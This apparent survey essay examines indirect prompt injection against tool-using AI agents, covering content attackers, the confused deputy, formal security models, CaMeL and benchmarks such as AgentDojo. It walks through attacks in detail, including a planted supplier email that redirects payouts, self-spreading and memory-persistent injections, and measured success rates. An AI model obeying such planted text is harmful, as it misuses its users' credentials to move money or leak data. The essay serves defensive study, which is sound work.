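# Attackers who can write what an AI agent reads but cannot log in

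## What the attacker controls and what stays out of reach

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads text, picks a tool such as a mail client or a payment service, and acts on the result. Companies give agents credentials to let them answer customers, issue refunds and change records without a person at each step. But much of what an agent reads comes from outsiders, and any of them can write instructions into a web page, an email or a document in the hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the attack works, the agent makes the harmful request with its own valid credentials, so the attacker needs no password and the receiving system logs an ordinary request from a known client.

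The problem involves both machine learning, where researchers study why a model follows text that it should only have read, and access control, a much older part of computer security that deals with who may do what on a system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sought public comment on questions as basic as how to hold an agent to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and which controls limit the damage once an injection has succeeded.

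### The agent loop

Before each step, software assembles the text that the model will read. This includes the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request, and the results of earlier tool calls, such as the body of an email, the contents of a page, or a database row. Some agents also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents that match a query and adds them to the model's input before it answers. All of this goes into one context window, which holds the text that the model can take in at one time. Developers usually mark where each part begins, which helps, but the model still processes a single sequence, and nothing in its design forces it to treat one passage as an order and the next as mere information.

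The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request with a tool's name and argument values. The call is only text until ordinary software parses it, finds the matching tool, attaches a stored credential and sends the request to the outside system. The model chooses the action but doesn't need to see the credential that authorizes it. The result of the call goes back into the context window, and the next round begins. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, summarizes the cycle as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, repeated until the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses.

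For example, a company might use an agent to handle mail from suppliers. The company's payment system pays one of them at `acct_MERCHANT_001`. An employee asks the agent to work through the morning's mail, which includes a message an outsider wrote in that supplier's name. The message announces a new bank account and asks the reader to update the records before the next payment. The model emits a call to the `update_payout_account` tool with `acct_ATTACKER_999` as the new value. This call is privileged, meaning it uses authority the attacker lacks.

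The tool and account names come from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of agent frameworks. The supplier's mail is an illustration built around them. The paper's demonstration used a fixed output in place of the model and a mocked backend in place of the payment system, so it shows what software does with such a call once a model has emitted it, but not how often a real model would emit one.

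### Planted instructions, 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is outside the conversation. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, typing into the chat box to get round a model's restrictions. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so letting a model process a stranger's page comes close to running a stranger's program. They sorted the possible harms into six groups: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability.

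Researchers tested this kind of attack on a chat application they built with OpenAI's models. The application had tools for searching, reading web pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and keeping notes, and every tool returned content the researchers had prepared. In one demonstration, an email contained instructions that led the model to look up the user's contacts and send them the same instructions. In another, the model copied part of the planted text into its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it followed the planted instructions again.

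The same researchers also attacked two real products. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, then ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions hidden in the page's comments steered it. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a jailbreak (text meant to defeat a model's restrictions), but not when similar text appeared in a page. Results were weaker with GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, because planted comments lost much of their effect inside larger programs. This qualitative evidence from 2023 systems shows that attackers can steer a model through content it reads, but it doesn't provide a success rate for any agent now in use.

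### The content attacker

The person who wrote the supplier's message is a content attacker, someone who can write some of what an agent reads but has no credentials for the systems the agent acts on. Mellafe Zuvic writes that this adversary "controls content, not code". The attacker can use several kinds of writing.

- A web page or a social media post waits until a search brings it in. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions invisible to a human visitor still reached the model.
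- An email or a support ticket goes straight to the agent's queue, so the attacker need not wait for anyone to search.
- A shared document can sit in a folder or an index for months before a query matches it.
- A message in a public chat channel reaches any agent that monitors or searches the channel.
- Text can also travel through another agent, which reads the planted passage and hands its summary to a second agent that holds the credential.

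The attacker needs little knowledge of the target. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, wrote posts on a public forum by hand and tested them on commercial web agents whose inner workings they did not know. If the user was already logged in to email in the browser, they could get the agents to send phishing emails from the user's account to the user's contacts without stealing the password. The agents they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the finding is more relevant to the threat model than to how well any current product resists attack.

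A content attacker has no stolen credential and cannot forge a cryptographic signature. He cannot change the agent's code, the tools, the operator's policy or the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an open agent system, sets nearly the same limits for what it calls the external content attacker. It adds that the attacker cannot inspect the model's internal states while the model runs, which rules out methods that tune an attack against those states.

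The attacker starts with these limits, but a successful attack can loosen them. An agent that can read a stored password and send email may email the password out. An agent that can edit its own permissions may widen them at a stranger's suggestion. If the agent can write the policy, a content attacker can reach it through the agent without having access to the file. For this reason Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from model output at any stage, even while an operator is drafting it.

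### Three attackers with other means

A credential thief has a copy of the agent's token and doesn't need the agent. He can send his own request to the payment service and name any account, so he doesn't depend on persuading a model. Companies defend against him by encrypting traffic, issuing tokens that expire quickly and revoking the ones that leak. These measures achieve little against a content attacker, because the token was never stolen. Revoking it stops the attack only by stopping the agent, and the attacker can exploit the replacement token with another planted message.

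The authenticated low-privilege user misuses their own account. Deng and colleagues describe a malicious tenant, a legitimate customer of a shared system who tries to reach other customers' data or run commands on the host. The operator knows which account is responsible and can have the agent check each action against that user's permissions. The same check does not stop the supplier's message, because the employee who asked the agent to read the mail is honest and may well have permission to change payout accounts. There may also be no account to restrict, since a malicious content provider, as Dehghantanha points out, may not be a user of the agent system at all.

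An attacker who supplies a tampered model acts earlier, by training a hidden behaviour into the weights that a trigger phrase later sets off. Deng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the weights are sound. Mellafe Zuvic observes that tampered weights and planted instructions both lead to a proposed tool call with a bad argument, so a check on the call can stop either attack, whatever the cause. A defence that relies on the model's own judgement, such as training it to disregard planted instructions, may help against a malicious email but offers no assurance when the attacker trained the model.

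Real attackers can combine these methods. Someone who takes over a supplier's mailbox has stolen a credential, and fraudulent messages sent from it will pass any check of their origin. But that person is still a content attacker with respect to the payment system, because they have no credentials for it.

### What a credential proves

Authentication, as NIST defines it, verifies the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization, as used here, decides whether the party making a request may take that particular action. This is more specific than one of the definitions NIST lists, which is a right or permission to access a system resource. For example, a party may have the right to access the payout settings without being allowed to enter a particular account number there.

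Most agents reach outside services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on her behalf without giving it her password. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is the primary method of authorizing access in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The application receives an access token, typically a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A valid token is evidence that an authorization server issued a grant for a certain scope and time, normally with the resource owner's approval, but not of who is presenting the token, what prompted the request, or whether the owner wants this request carried out. The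 guide *Authorization vs Authentication* compares the token with a hotel key card, which opens the room for the length of the stay and carries no record of how the front desk identified the guest. The content attacker never holds the token, but writes text that leads the agent to use it.

### Four checks on one payout change

The call that would move the payout from `acct_MERCHANT_001` to `acct_ATTACKER_999` meets four common checks on its way to the payment system.

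The session check confirms that a logged-in employee opened the conversation with the agent, which is true, and her session is still live. The outsider's message entered that session later, as the result of a tool call, and the check doesn't cover tool results.

The service checks the token next. Under the rules that Jones and Hardt set out, it rejects a token that is expired, revoked or malformed, and it rejects a request that needs more privilege than the token provides. The agent's token is current, and its scope includes changes to payout accounts because suppliers sometimes change banks and the company wanted the agent to handle that. The token's entitlement, which is everything it allows its holder to reach, covers the payout account field whatever number the agent enters.

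The agent's own software then checks the tool name against the developer's list of allowed tools, which includes `update_payout_account`. Deciding in advance which tools an agent may use is called capability gating. It would have stopped a call to a tool for deleting the customer database if the developer had left that tool off the list, but it cannot distinguish a good use of a listed tool from a bad one.

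Last, a schema checks whether the argument has the right type and shape. The tool requires text that looks like an account identifier, and `acct_ATTACKER_999` passes because it has the same form as the identifier it replaces. A real attacker would use an identifier that doesn't contain the word "ATTACKER".

All four checks give the same results for the legitimate update and the fraudulent one, and making the checks stricter or looser would not change that. The two calls differ only in the value of one argument. Telling them apart requires per-call authorization, which checks each tool call, including its actual argument values, before it runs. Here, that means comparing the proposed account with a list of verified accounts that the operator keeps where no model output can alter it. Mellafe Zuvic's audit examines how far common frameworks provide such a check by default.

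The designers of OAuth had already encountered this gap in ordinary banking software. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope suffices for permission to read a profile but cannot express permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their extension adds a field where an application can state the amount and the payee's name and account, so that the user consents to those details and the servers enforce them. If the token were tied to `acct_MERCHANT_001` in this way, the attacker's call would fail the token check. The protection depends on when and how someone consents. If the agent reads the message first and then requests a token for the new account, a person still has to notice that the account on the consent screen is wrong.

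### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this kind of failure its name in computer security. It describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory named SYSX. It also recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had its licence and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

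Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The user was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. In his analysis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one a given write should use. The file's name and the permission to write to it came through separate mechanisms, so whoever supplied the name could use the compiler's permission. A confused deputy is a program that another party leads into misusing the authority it holds. Computer scientists have since formalized the idea.

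Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and authority over things other than files needed further mechanisms. Hardy came to prefer the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records cannot pass one for them. Capability gating, despite its name, is much weaker because it fixes the list of tools but leaves their arguments as free text. It therefore still separates names from permissions, which Hardy blamed for the original problem.

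The payment agent acts with the company's authority but takes the account number from a stranger, and in one respect it is harder to protect than the compiler. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model writes every argument from one context that mixes the employee's instructions with the email, and an ordinary tool call doesn't record that `acct_ATTACKER_999` came from the email. Having the model declare whose authority it is using wouldn't fix this, because the attacker's text can influence that declaration too. Hardy's remedy does work if the developer gives the agent a tool that pays the supplier at the account on file and accepts no account number. The agent then can't send money to the planted account, but if a supplier really has changed banks, it also can't pay the new account until a person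 or a verified process outside the agent updates the record.

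## Formal models of a trusted agent under outside influence

Hardy described one program on one machine. To reason about agents in general, researchers must define exactly what an outsider can influence, which actions count as safe, and which parts of the system a security argument may rely on. Several groups attempted this between late 2025 and September 2026. They agree that a valid credential is little evidence that an agent's next call is safe, but they disagree about terminology and about how much a security argument should rely on the model to resist an attack.

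### The stochastic deputy

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies a hotel-management service that stores the records of many customers, called tenants, in one database and must keep each tenant's records from the others. Three of the four authors work for the company that runs the service. The paper defines a stochastic deputy as a deputy that meets three conditions.

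- It holds authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
- Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness. The same input may lead to different choices, and no proof ties a choice to what the requester is entitled to.
- Instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can compete with the person it works for.

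Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. It behaved the same way every time and received the file name as a separate argument, so a programmer could repair it once and expect the repair to hold. Each of the other two conditions rules out one way of repairing an agent. Because instructions and data share a channel, a developer can't rely on teaching the model to check whose authority it is using. Testing can't certify the selection, because nothing guarantees it. Baig and colleagues point out that passing a number of trials limits the likely failure rate but doesn't show that failure is impossible. For example, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and only for attacks like the ones in the test.

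Randomness matters less than the name suggests. A deterministic model would still take instructions and data through one channel, and an attacker who found a wording that worked could use it every time. The defender's main difficulty is the lack of a proof, which the definition puts in the same condition as randomness.

In ordinary services, a program usually names the tenant whose records it wants, and the service returns them if the program's credential covers that tenant. Baig and colleagues argue that this relies on an unstated assumption that the program's own code determines which tenant it names, so an outsider who controls neither the code nor the credential cannot influence the choice. With an agent, the model names the tenant, so such an outsider can change the choice by writing a support ticket or a supplier's PDF that the agent reads.

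The premise was never quite true of older software either. The Tymshare user controlled neither the compiler's code nor its licence, but he still chose the file name. In ordinary code, though, a programmer can read the source to trace which outside values reach which arguments, and add checks there. In an agent, any passage in the context may affect any argument, so there is no short list of points to check. The rest of the paper's argument needs only this weaker claim.

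### What one successful injection can reach

Let p be the person or service whose credential the agent uses, E(p) the set of tenants that the credential covers, and Rows(t) all the records that belong to tenant t. If an attacker can steer the choice of t, the records within reach are

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over all t in E(p)

The symbol ⋃ means union, so the formula pools every record of every tenant that the credential covers. It has no term for the tenant the user was working on.

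Suppose a hotel chain has 5,000 reservation records per hotel (the numbers here are invented). A clerk's credential covers one hotel, so Reachable(p) holds 5,000 records. A regional manager's credential covers hotels 1 to 40, so hers holds 200,000. The manager asks her agent about arrivals at hotel 12, where a guest has planted instructions in a booking note. If the instructions work, the agent may request records from hotel 31 instead. The service approves the request because it refuses only hotels outside her forty. Her question needed at most 5,000 records, but her broad credential exposed the other 195,000 too. If the clerk's agent read the same note, it could expose every record at the clerk's hotel but none at the others.

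The formula covers only reading. Once the rows for hotel 31 are in the agent's context, a content attacker still needs a way to get them out, such as a tool that sends email. Baig and colleagues skip this step by assuming a stronger adversary, who can read everything the tools return, send requests directly to the tool server and hold his own valid low-privilege credential. The formula also doesn't describe the payout change from `acct_MERCHANT_001` to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, where the agent writes the wrong value to the right record.

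Their remedy removes the tenant from the tool's arguments, takes the entitlement from a signed token, and filters the records below the agent. They also tested it in a 373-trial experiment. They say that classical remedies for a confused deputy assume the deputy can tell instructions from data, but they also trace their own design to Hardy's capabilities, which likewise stop a caller from applying someone else's permission to a name the caller chose.

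The design's formal goal, scope confinement, requires that every row the agent gets back belong to a tenant in E(p), whatever calls the agent makes. E(p) is the same set as Reachable(p), so the manager's agent can still reach 200,000 records, although an attacker can no longer move the boundary by persuading the model. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that scope confinement doesn't restrict an agent to the one tenant intended for a session. To reduce the number of reachable records to 5,000, someone has to issue a token for hotel 12 alone before the agent reads the booking note.

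### Injection as a bypass of authorization

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and described the same problem in terms of who passes authority to whom. They arrange the parties in five layers: the human user, the company that operates the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools and services they use. Authority starts with the user and the operator and should only narrow as it moves down. A mailbox or database in the bottom layer is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of text written by strangers. In an indirect injection, the agent acts on text that entered as data in the bottom layer as if the user had issued it.

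The paper separates these roles with two graphs. A delegation graph records who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. The session and token checks in the supplier example use only the delegation graph. On this view, a sound decision at the tool call needs both graphs to establish that the authority exists and that the content behind the call is allowed to trigger its use.

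The damage therefore depends on the authority available when the attack succeeds, not on how clever the text is. A crude message to an agent that can pay suppliers is more dangerous than an ingenious one to an agent that can only summarize mail. Surapani and colleagues derive three rules for the software that checks calls. First, it should label every input with its source. Second, it should require fresh authorization for a write after the agent has read untrusted content, even if the write tool is on the agent's list. Third, it should track which documents influenced the current plan and treat values from untrusted ones more strictly. The second rule would stop the payout change until someone reauthorized it, though an employee who approved it without looking at the account number would let it through. The third is the hardest to carry out because nobody has a reliable way to trace influence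 through a model.

### Planted instructions, forbidden flows and bent judgments

Some hostile text works without giving an order. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a compiler, which is correct if the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. An agent also translates, turning a request in ordinary language into tool calls and then into operations on a computer. The paper therefore proposes a similar guarantee, called intent-to-execution integrity, that what is executed matches what the user intended. It divides this guarantee into four properties, three of which concern the data an agent reads.

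Instruction integrity requires that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize an email that contains a planted instruction to forward all files to an outside address. If the agent forwards the files, it violates this requirement because the user never asked it to.

Data flow integrity limits where information may travel between tool calls. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file causes the agent to include environment variables, which often hold passwords, in the report. A check on the tool and the recipient would miss the violation, which is in the body of the message, because the user did ask for an email to that teammate. The planted text is also an instruction, so the two categories overlap, but a forbidden flow can occur without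 an attacker, as when an agent loads credentials while debugging and later copies them into a message.

Judgment integrity concerns the conclusions the agent draws. An agent reviews a scientific paper that describes itself as widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in its field, and the agent gives it too high a score. The paper contains no order, no secret moves anywhere, and the agent calls only the tools it should. Qu and colleagues express the requirement as

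J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

An agent receives a user's request q, must read material d, and makes a decision J(q, d). If text δ is added to the material and would not change a correct reasoner's answer, it should not change the agent's decision either, so J(q, d + δ) should equal J(q, d).

The definition works well for flattery but is less clear for lies. The supplier's message makes a false claim that bears directly on the task. A reasoner who knew the supplier's real bank details would ignore the claim, but one who had only the email might reasonably believe it. The definition doesn't specify how much the correct reasoner knows, so we can't use it to tell whether the agent's judgment failed or the agent lacked a fact.

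The fourth property, tool integrity, covers a different attacker, one who supplies the tool. A third-party image generator that secretly copies the user's SSH key (a file used to log in to other machines) violates this property even if every instruction and judgment is sound.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are sufficient together. At any step an agent is either reasoning, constructing a call or executing one, and each way to corrupt a step violates one of the properties. The argument holds if the list of steps is complete and the properties hold perfectly. They reviewed the designs of eleven defence systems, without attacking them, and found that none fully enforced all four properties, although three partially enforced each one. They also expect judgment to remain the hardest to protect. Software can keep an untrusted document from influencing the choice of tool, but an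 agent reviewing a paper has to read it.

### Belief, intention and permission

*Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, December 2025), a survey, traces an attack through three stages in each cycle of an agent's work instead of sorting attacks by kind. At the belief stage, the agent forms a picture of the situation from its instructions, the documents it retrieves and the results of tools. At the intention stage, it turns that picture into a proposed plan. At the permission stage, the host system decides whether to carry out the plan. The mismatch in the title arises when an attacker has corrupted the first two stages and the host system still grants everything it granted before.

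In the supplier example, the agent comes to believe that the supplier has changed banks, plans a call to update the account, and gets permission because the token covers payout changes. A defender could act at any of these points by marking the email as unreliable, questioning the plan, or checking the value in the call. The survey places most existing defences at the belief and intention stages, and its table of the literature lists no dedicated mechanism for the permission stage. The survey is inconsistent about how many works it covers, giving the number as more than 200, 87 and 81 in different places.

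Shi and colleagues propose to connect the stages with a score. They multiply a trust score for belief by one for intention, divide the product by the risk of the action, and compare the result with a threshold:

(belief trust × intention trust) ÷ risk ≥ threshold

Belief trust combines the reliability of the sources, the model's confidence and its consistency across repeated attempts. Intention trust combines the trustworthiness of the tool with the safety of its likely output. Risk is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the effects could spread. If the result is high, the agent proceeds. If it is middling, a person decides, and if it is low, the action is blocked.

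Suppose the supplier's email gives a belief trust of 0.24, intention trust is 0.8, and changing a payout account has a risk of 0.9 (all invented scores). The result is about 0.21, far below any sensible threshold, so the system blocks the call. It would also block an honest email from the same supplier about a real change of bank, because the scores would be the same, so the method can identify a dangerous situation but not whether a particular message is false.

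The result also depends heavily on the chosen numbers. In one case study by Shi and colleagues, a phone assistant taps the screen at inhuman speed to buy tickets, and the scores they assign lead to a block. The threshold is 1.2 and trust can't exceed 1, so an action with a risk above about 0.83 fails even with complete trust. The scores run from 0 to 1, but they aren't probabilities of compromise, because Shi and colleagues didn't estimate how often such an action goes wrong.

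The survey also gives a proof that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. The proof uses an agent told to simulate an arbitrary computation and delete the system if the computation finishes. A program that could always predict whether such an agent deletes the system could solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in general. No advance inspection can therefore be perfect for arbitrary agents, but software outside the agent can still protect the system by refusing every deletion, which requires no prediction.

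### Two meanings of "confused deputy"

Hardy's term "confused deputy" now has two uses. Baig and colleagues call their stochastic deputy a variant of Hardy's, and Surapani and colleagues describe indirect injection as a variant in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. In both accounts, anyone can mislead the agent.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly. It records permissions as links between parties and resources. The attack occurs when an agent uses its own link to a resource to serve an authenticated user who has no such link. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches it from a database that only the agent may open. This is close to what happened at Tymshare, where a legitimate user reached a billing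 file through the compiler. The supplier's message falls outside the definition, because the attacker isn't the user and the user may be allowed to change the account.

A reader who misses the difference may choose the wrong remedy. Running the agent with the user's permissions stops the payroll request but not the supplier's message. Defending against the problem in the broad sense, which suits a content attacker, requires checking where the instruction or value came from.

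Siu and colleagues place the supplier's message in a separate category, indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's objective. The second condition excludes ordinary instructions that help the user, such as the instruction in an online recipe to set the oven to 350°F. A cooking agent that refused every instruction from a website would be useless.

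But the second condition makes the source test redundant. The paper's formula for a secure action combines four tests: whether the task stays on course, whether the action serves the objective, whether its instructions came from an authorized source, and whether information stays within permitted bounds. An action whose instructions came from an unauthenticated source still passes the source test if it serves the objective. Since the formula already requires every action to serve the objective, the source test never excludes anything by itself. In one of the paper's own examples, a recipe page tells the agent to pay for ingredients with a particular card. The paper classes this as a violation, but the purchase serves the user's objective, so it would pass both the objective test and the source test.

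The same gap affects the payout change. Whether the change serves the employee's objective depends on whether the supplier really changed banks, and the agent can't determine that from anything in its context window. Siu and colleagues present their tests as ideals that real systems can only approximate, and they say that finding which input caused an action is an open problem. They don't claim that the four properties are complete, and their model covers one agent acting for one user.

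### The comparison with SQL injection

If the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, it matters whether someone will eventually fix that. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the best-known case for doubt.

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a query, the text contains SQL, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the database the structure of the query first and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. This works because a database already treats commands and data differently.

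David C argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. If a job applicant hides an order to approve him in his CV, the recruiter's request and the applicant's order are both part of that text. Training the model to prefer the recruiter's request, or marking the CV as data, imposes a distinction on a system that doesn't have one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers mitigated SQL injection, and he calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain whatever the agent's tools allow, restrict those tools with ordinary software, and avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

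The trade publication Help Net Security (2026) reported in *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* that most security researchers think prompt injection can't be prevented. The article cites the NCSC post and a remark by the researcher Johann Rehberger, whom David C thanks for discussions of that post. Two connected sources are weak evidence of a consensus, whatever the merits of the argument.

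Software outside the model can keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data, as two related designs, CaMeL and Fides, show. CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. A separate interpreter runs that sequence, and rules based on each value's origin limit where it may go. A hostile email can supply a value to a planned call but can't add a new call, even if it manipulates the model that reads it. A parameterized query similarly fixes its structure before the untrusted text arrives. Qu and colleagues judge that CaMeL fully enforces instruction integrity and data flow integrity.

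The reply refutes the claim that nothing like the SQL fix is possible, but not what David C says about the model itself. He cites CaMeL's designers and recommends this kind of safeguard, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Under the fix, an agent must plan before it reads anything untrusted, so it does badly at tasks where the next step depends on what it finds, such as working through a mailbox. Relaxing the rule makes the agent more useful but brings back the original confusion. The fix also does not protect the model's judgment, so a flattering paper can still sway a model that scores it.

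Parameterized queries have a similar limit. They stop a visitor's text from becoming a command, but they will still store a false account number in the right field. CaMeL can prevent this fraud if someone writes a rule that no value from an email may reach the payout tool, but that rule also blocks honest updates sent by email.

### Full control or a probability of compromise

A designer who accepts that models sometimes fail must still decide how to represent the failure. Baig and colleagues give the attacker complete control of the agent's behaviour, including every tool call and every argument, and require the security goal to hold anyway. David C similarly tells designers to imagine handing the attacker the tools.

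A guarantee proved under this assumption doesn't depend on which model the company uses, so it still holds after a model update or against a new style of attack. The designer also doesn't have to predict the behavior of a system that nobody fully understands. But the assumption treats an agent that obeys half of all planted instructions the same as one that obeys one in a million, though the difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing between them. And if the agent's job includes sending money to new accounts, the assumption implies that it can send money to the attacker, so the designer has to limit the amount, require approval or drop the task.

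Full control also covers only the routes the designer has listed. An agent with command-line access may be able to change files treated as fixed in the security argument. Baig and colleagues therefore state that they assume every request passes through the filter and nobody changes the scope after the system sets it.

The alternative is to assign a probability that an attack succeeds. None of these works bases its model on such a probability. Baig and colleagues measured how often injected instructions succeeded against several models, but their security argument doesn't use those rates, and the trust score that Shi and colleagues propose isn't a probability. A probability would let a company compare defences and decide whether a further safeguard is worth its cost, but it changes with the model, the wording and the attacker's persistence. If a defence let through 2% of attempts, to take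 an invented figure, and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 50 messages would have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Surapani and colleagues argue that a residual rate of a few percent may be tolerable for the quality of text, but not for actions that nobody can undo.

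The full-control assumption is safer for costly or irreversible actions, because the company needs a limit that holds even when the model fails. For small, reversible actions, a measured rate can be enough. If an agent may issue up to 100 refunds a day of at most £20 each, the full-control assumption gives a worst-case loss of £2,000 a day. A shop that can't bear that loss should lower the cap before considering the rate. Otherwise, it may use an estimated rate to decide how closely to watch the refunds.

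Neither choice gives the number of attacks a company should expect. To estimate its losses, the company needs to know how many hostile messages arrive, what share succeed, and how much harm each success does. Reachable(p) bounds only the part of that harm that comes from reading, and it doesn't measure how many messages arrive or succeed. Two managers whose credentials each cover forty hotels have equally large exposures, even if one receives planted text every week and the other never does.

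The same caution applies to the broader claims in this literature. Siu and colleagues fitted the attacks documented in 87 papers into their framework, which suggests that their categories are useful. But those papers don't show how often criminals use each attack, because researchers choose attacks to publish for being new or instructive. David C warns, by analogy, of a wave of breaches like the one that followed the spread of SQL databases on the web, when attacks peaked around 2010. Testing this forecast requires measuring how often attacks succeed against particular agents and counting the planted instructions that people write outside the laboratory.

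## Experiments with instructions planted in prompts, web pages and tool results

To measure how often planted instructions work, researchers attack an agent in a small simulated environment. They give the agent a legitimate task and the attacker a goal, choose where the attacker can write, and define what counts as a successful attack. These choices affect the measured success rate, so two careful studies can report very different rates for the same model.

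### How researchers build a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that many later studies reuse. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office with email, calendar and file storage. In the bank, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each of the bank's 16 user tasks with each of its 9 attacker goals gives 144 test cases. The first release had 629 cases across the four settings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a more recent count of over 900.

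In AgentDojo, the attacker can write only where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the designers can put the planted text where an agent doing the task is likely to read it. An AgentDojo success rate is therefore roughly the chance that an attack works once the agent has read the text. Outside the laboratory, an agent may never come across the planted text, and the success rate doesn't account for that.

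Ordinary code scores each run by comparing the stored data before and after it, checking, for example, whether money went to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report the attack success rate, but an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on that measure. They therefore also report how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, and how many it completes under attack without doing anything the attacker wanted.

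All-or-nothing scoring can hide harm. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0% on this goal, although it often did one of the two. An attack that leaked the information without getting the hotel booked would still count as a failure.

GPT-4o's other results from 2024 are out of date, but they show how much the setting and wording matter. Attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where outsiders controlled much of what the tools returned. Across all four settings, the rate was 45.8% when the planted text named neither the model nor the user. Naming both correctly raised it only to 47.7%, while getting one of the names wrong cut it to about 23%.

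InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024, gave the model a single hostile tool result and recorded what it did next, but didn't test whether the agent would have called that tool. Agent Security Bench, from 2025, pairs agents with attack tools in 400 cases. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still used Agent Security Bench as a second test beside AgentDojo, but trained its agents on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as having longer jobs in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with some third-party instructions that help the user. An agent therefore can't do well on AgentDyn by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document.

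### Attempted calls and completed harm

After a planted message leads the model to request a payout change from `acct_MERCHANT_001` to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, the attack can still fail at several points. For the attacker to keep any money, software has to run the model's tool call, the payment service has to accept it, someone has to make the next payment, and the company has to fail to recover that payment. Studies measure success at different points in this sequence but use the term "attack success rate" for all of them.

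Mellafe Zuvic counts an attempt as a success when the model issues an unauthorized call or produces a canary, a unique string that shows it obeyed the planted text. The calls run in a sandbox, so no money moves and no secrets leak. If a model issues an unauthorized payment call in 60 of 100 trials, the attack success rate is 60%, even if the company would lose nothing because its payment tool rejects accounts that aren't already on file. AgentDojo also requires the call to change data in a simulated bank, but that bank has no fraud department and no customers who would notice a missing payment.

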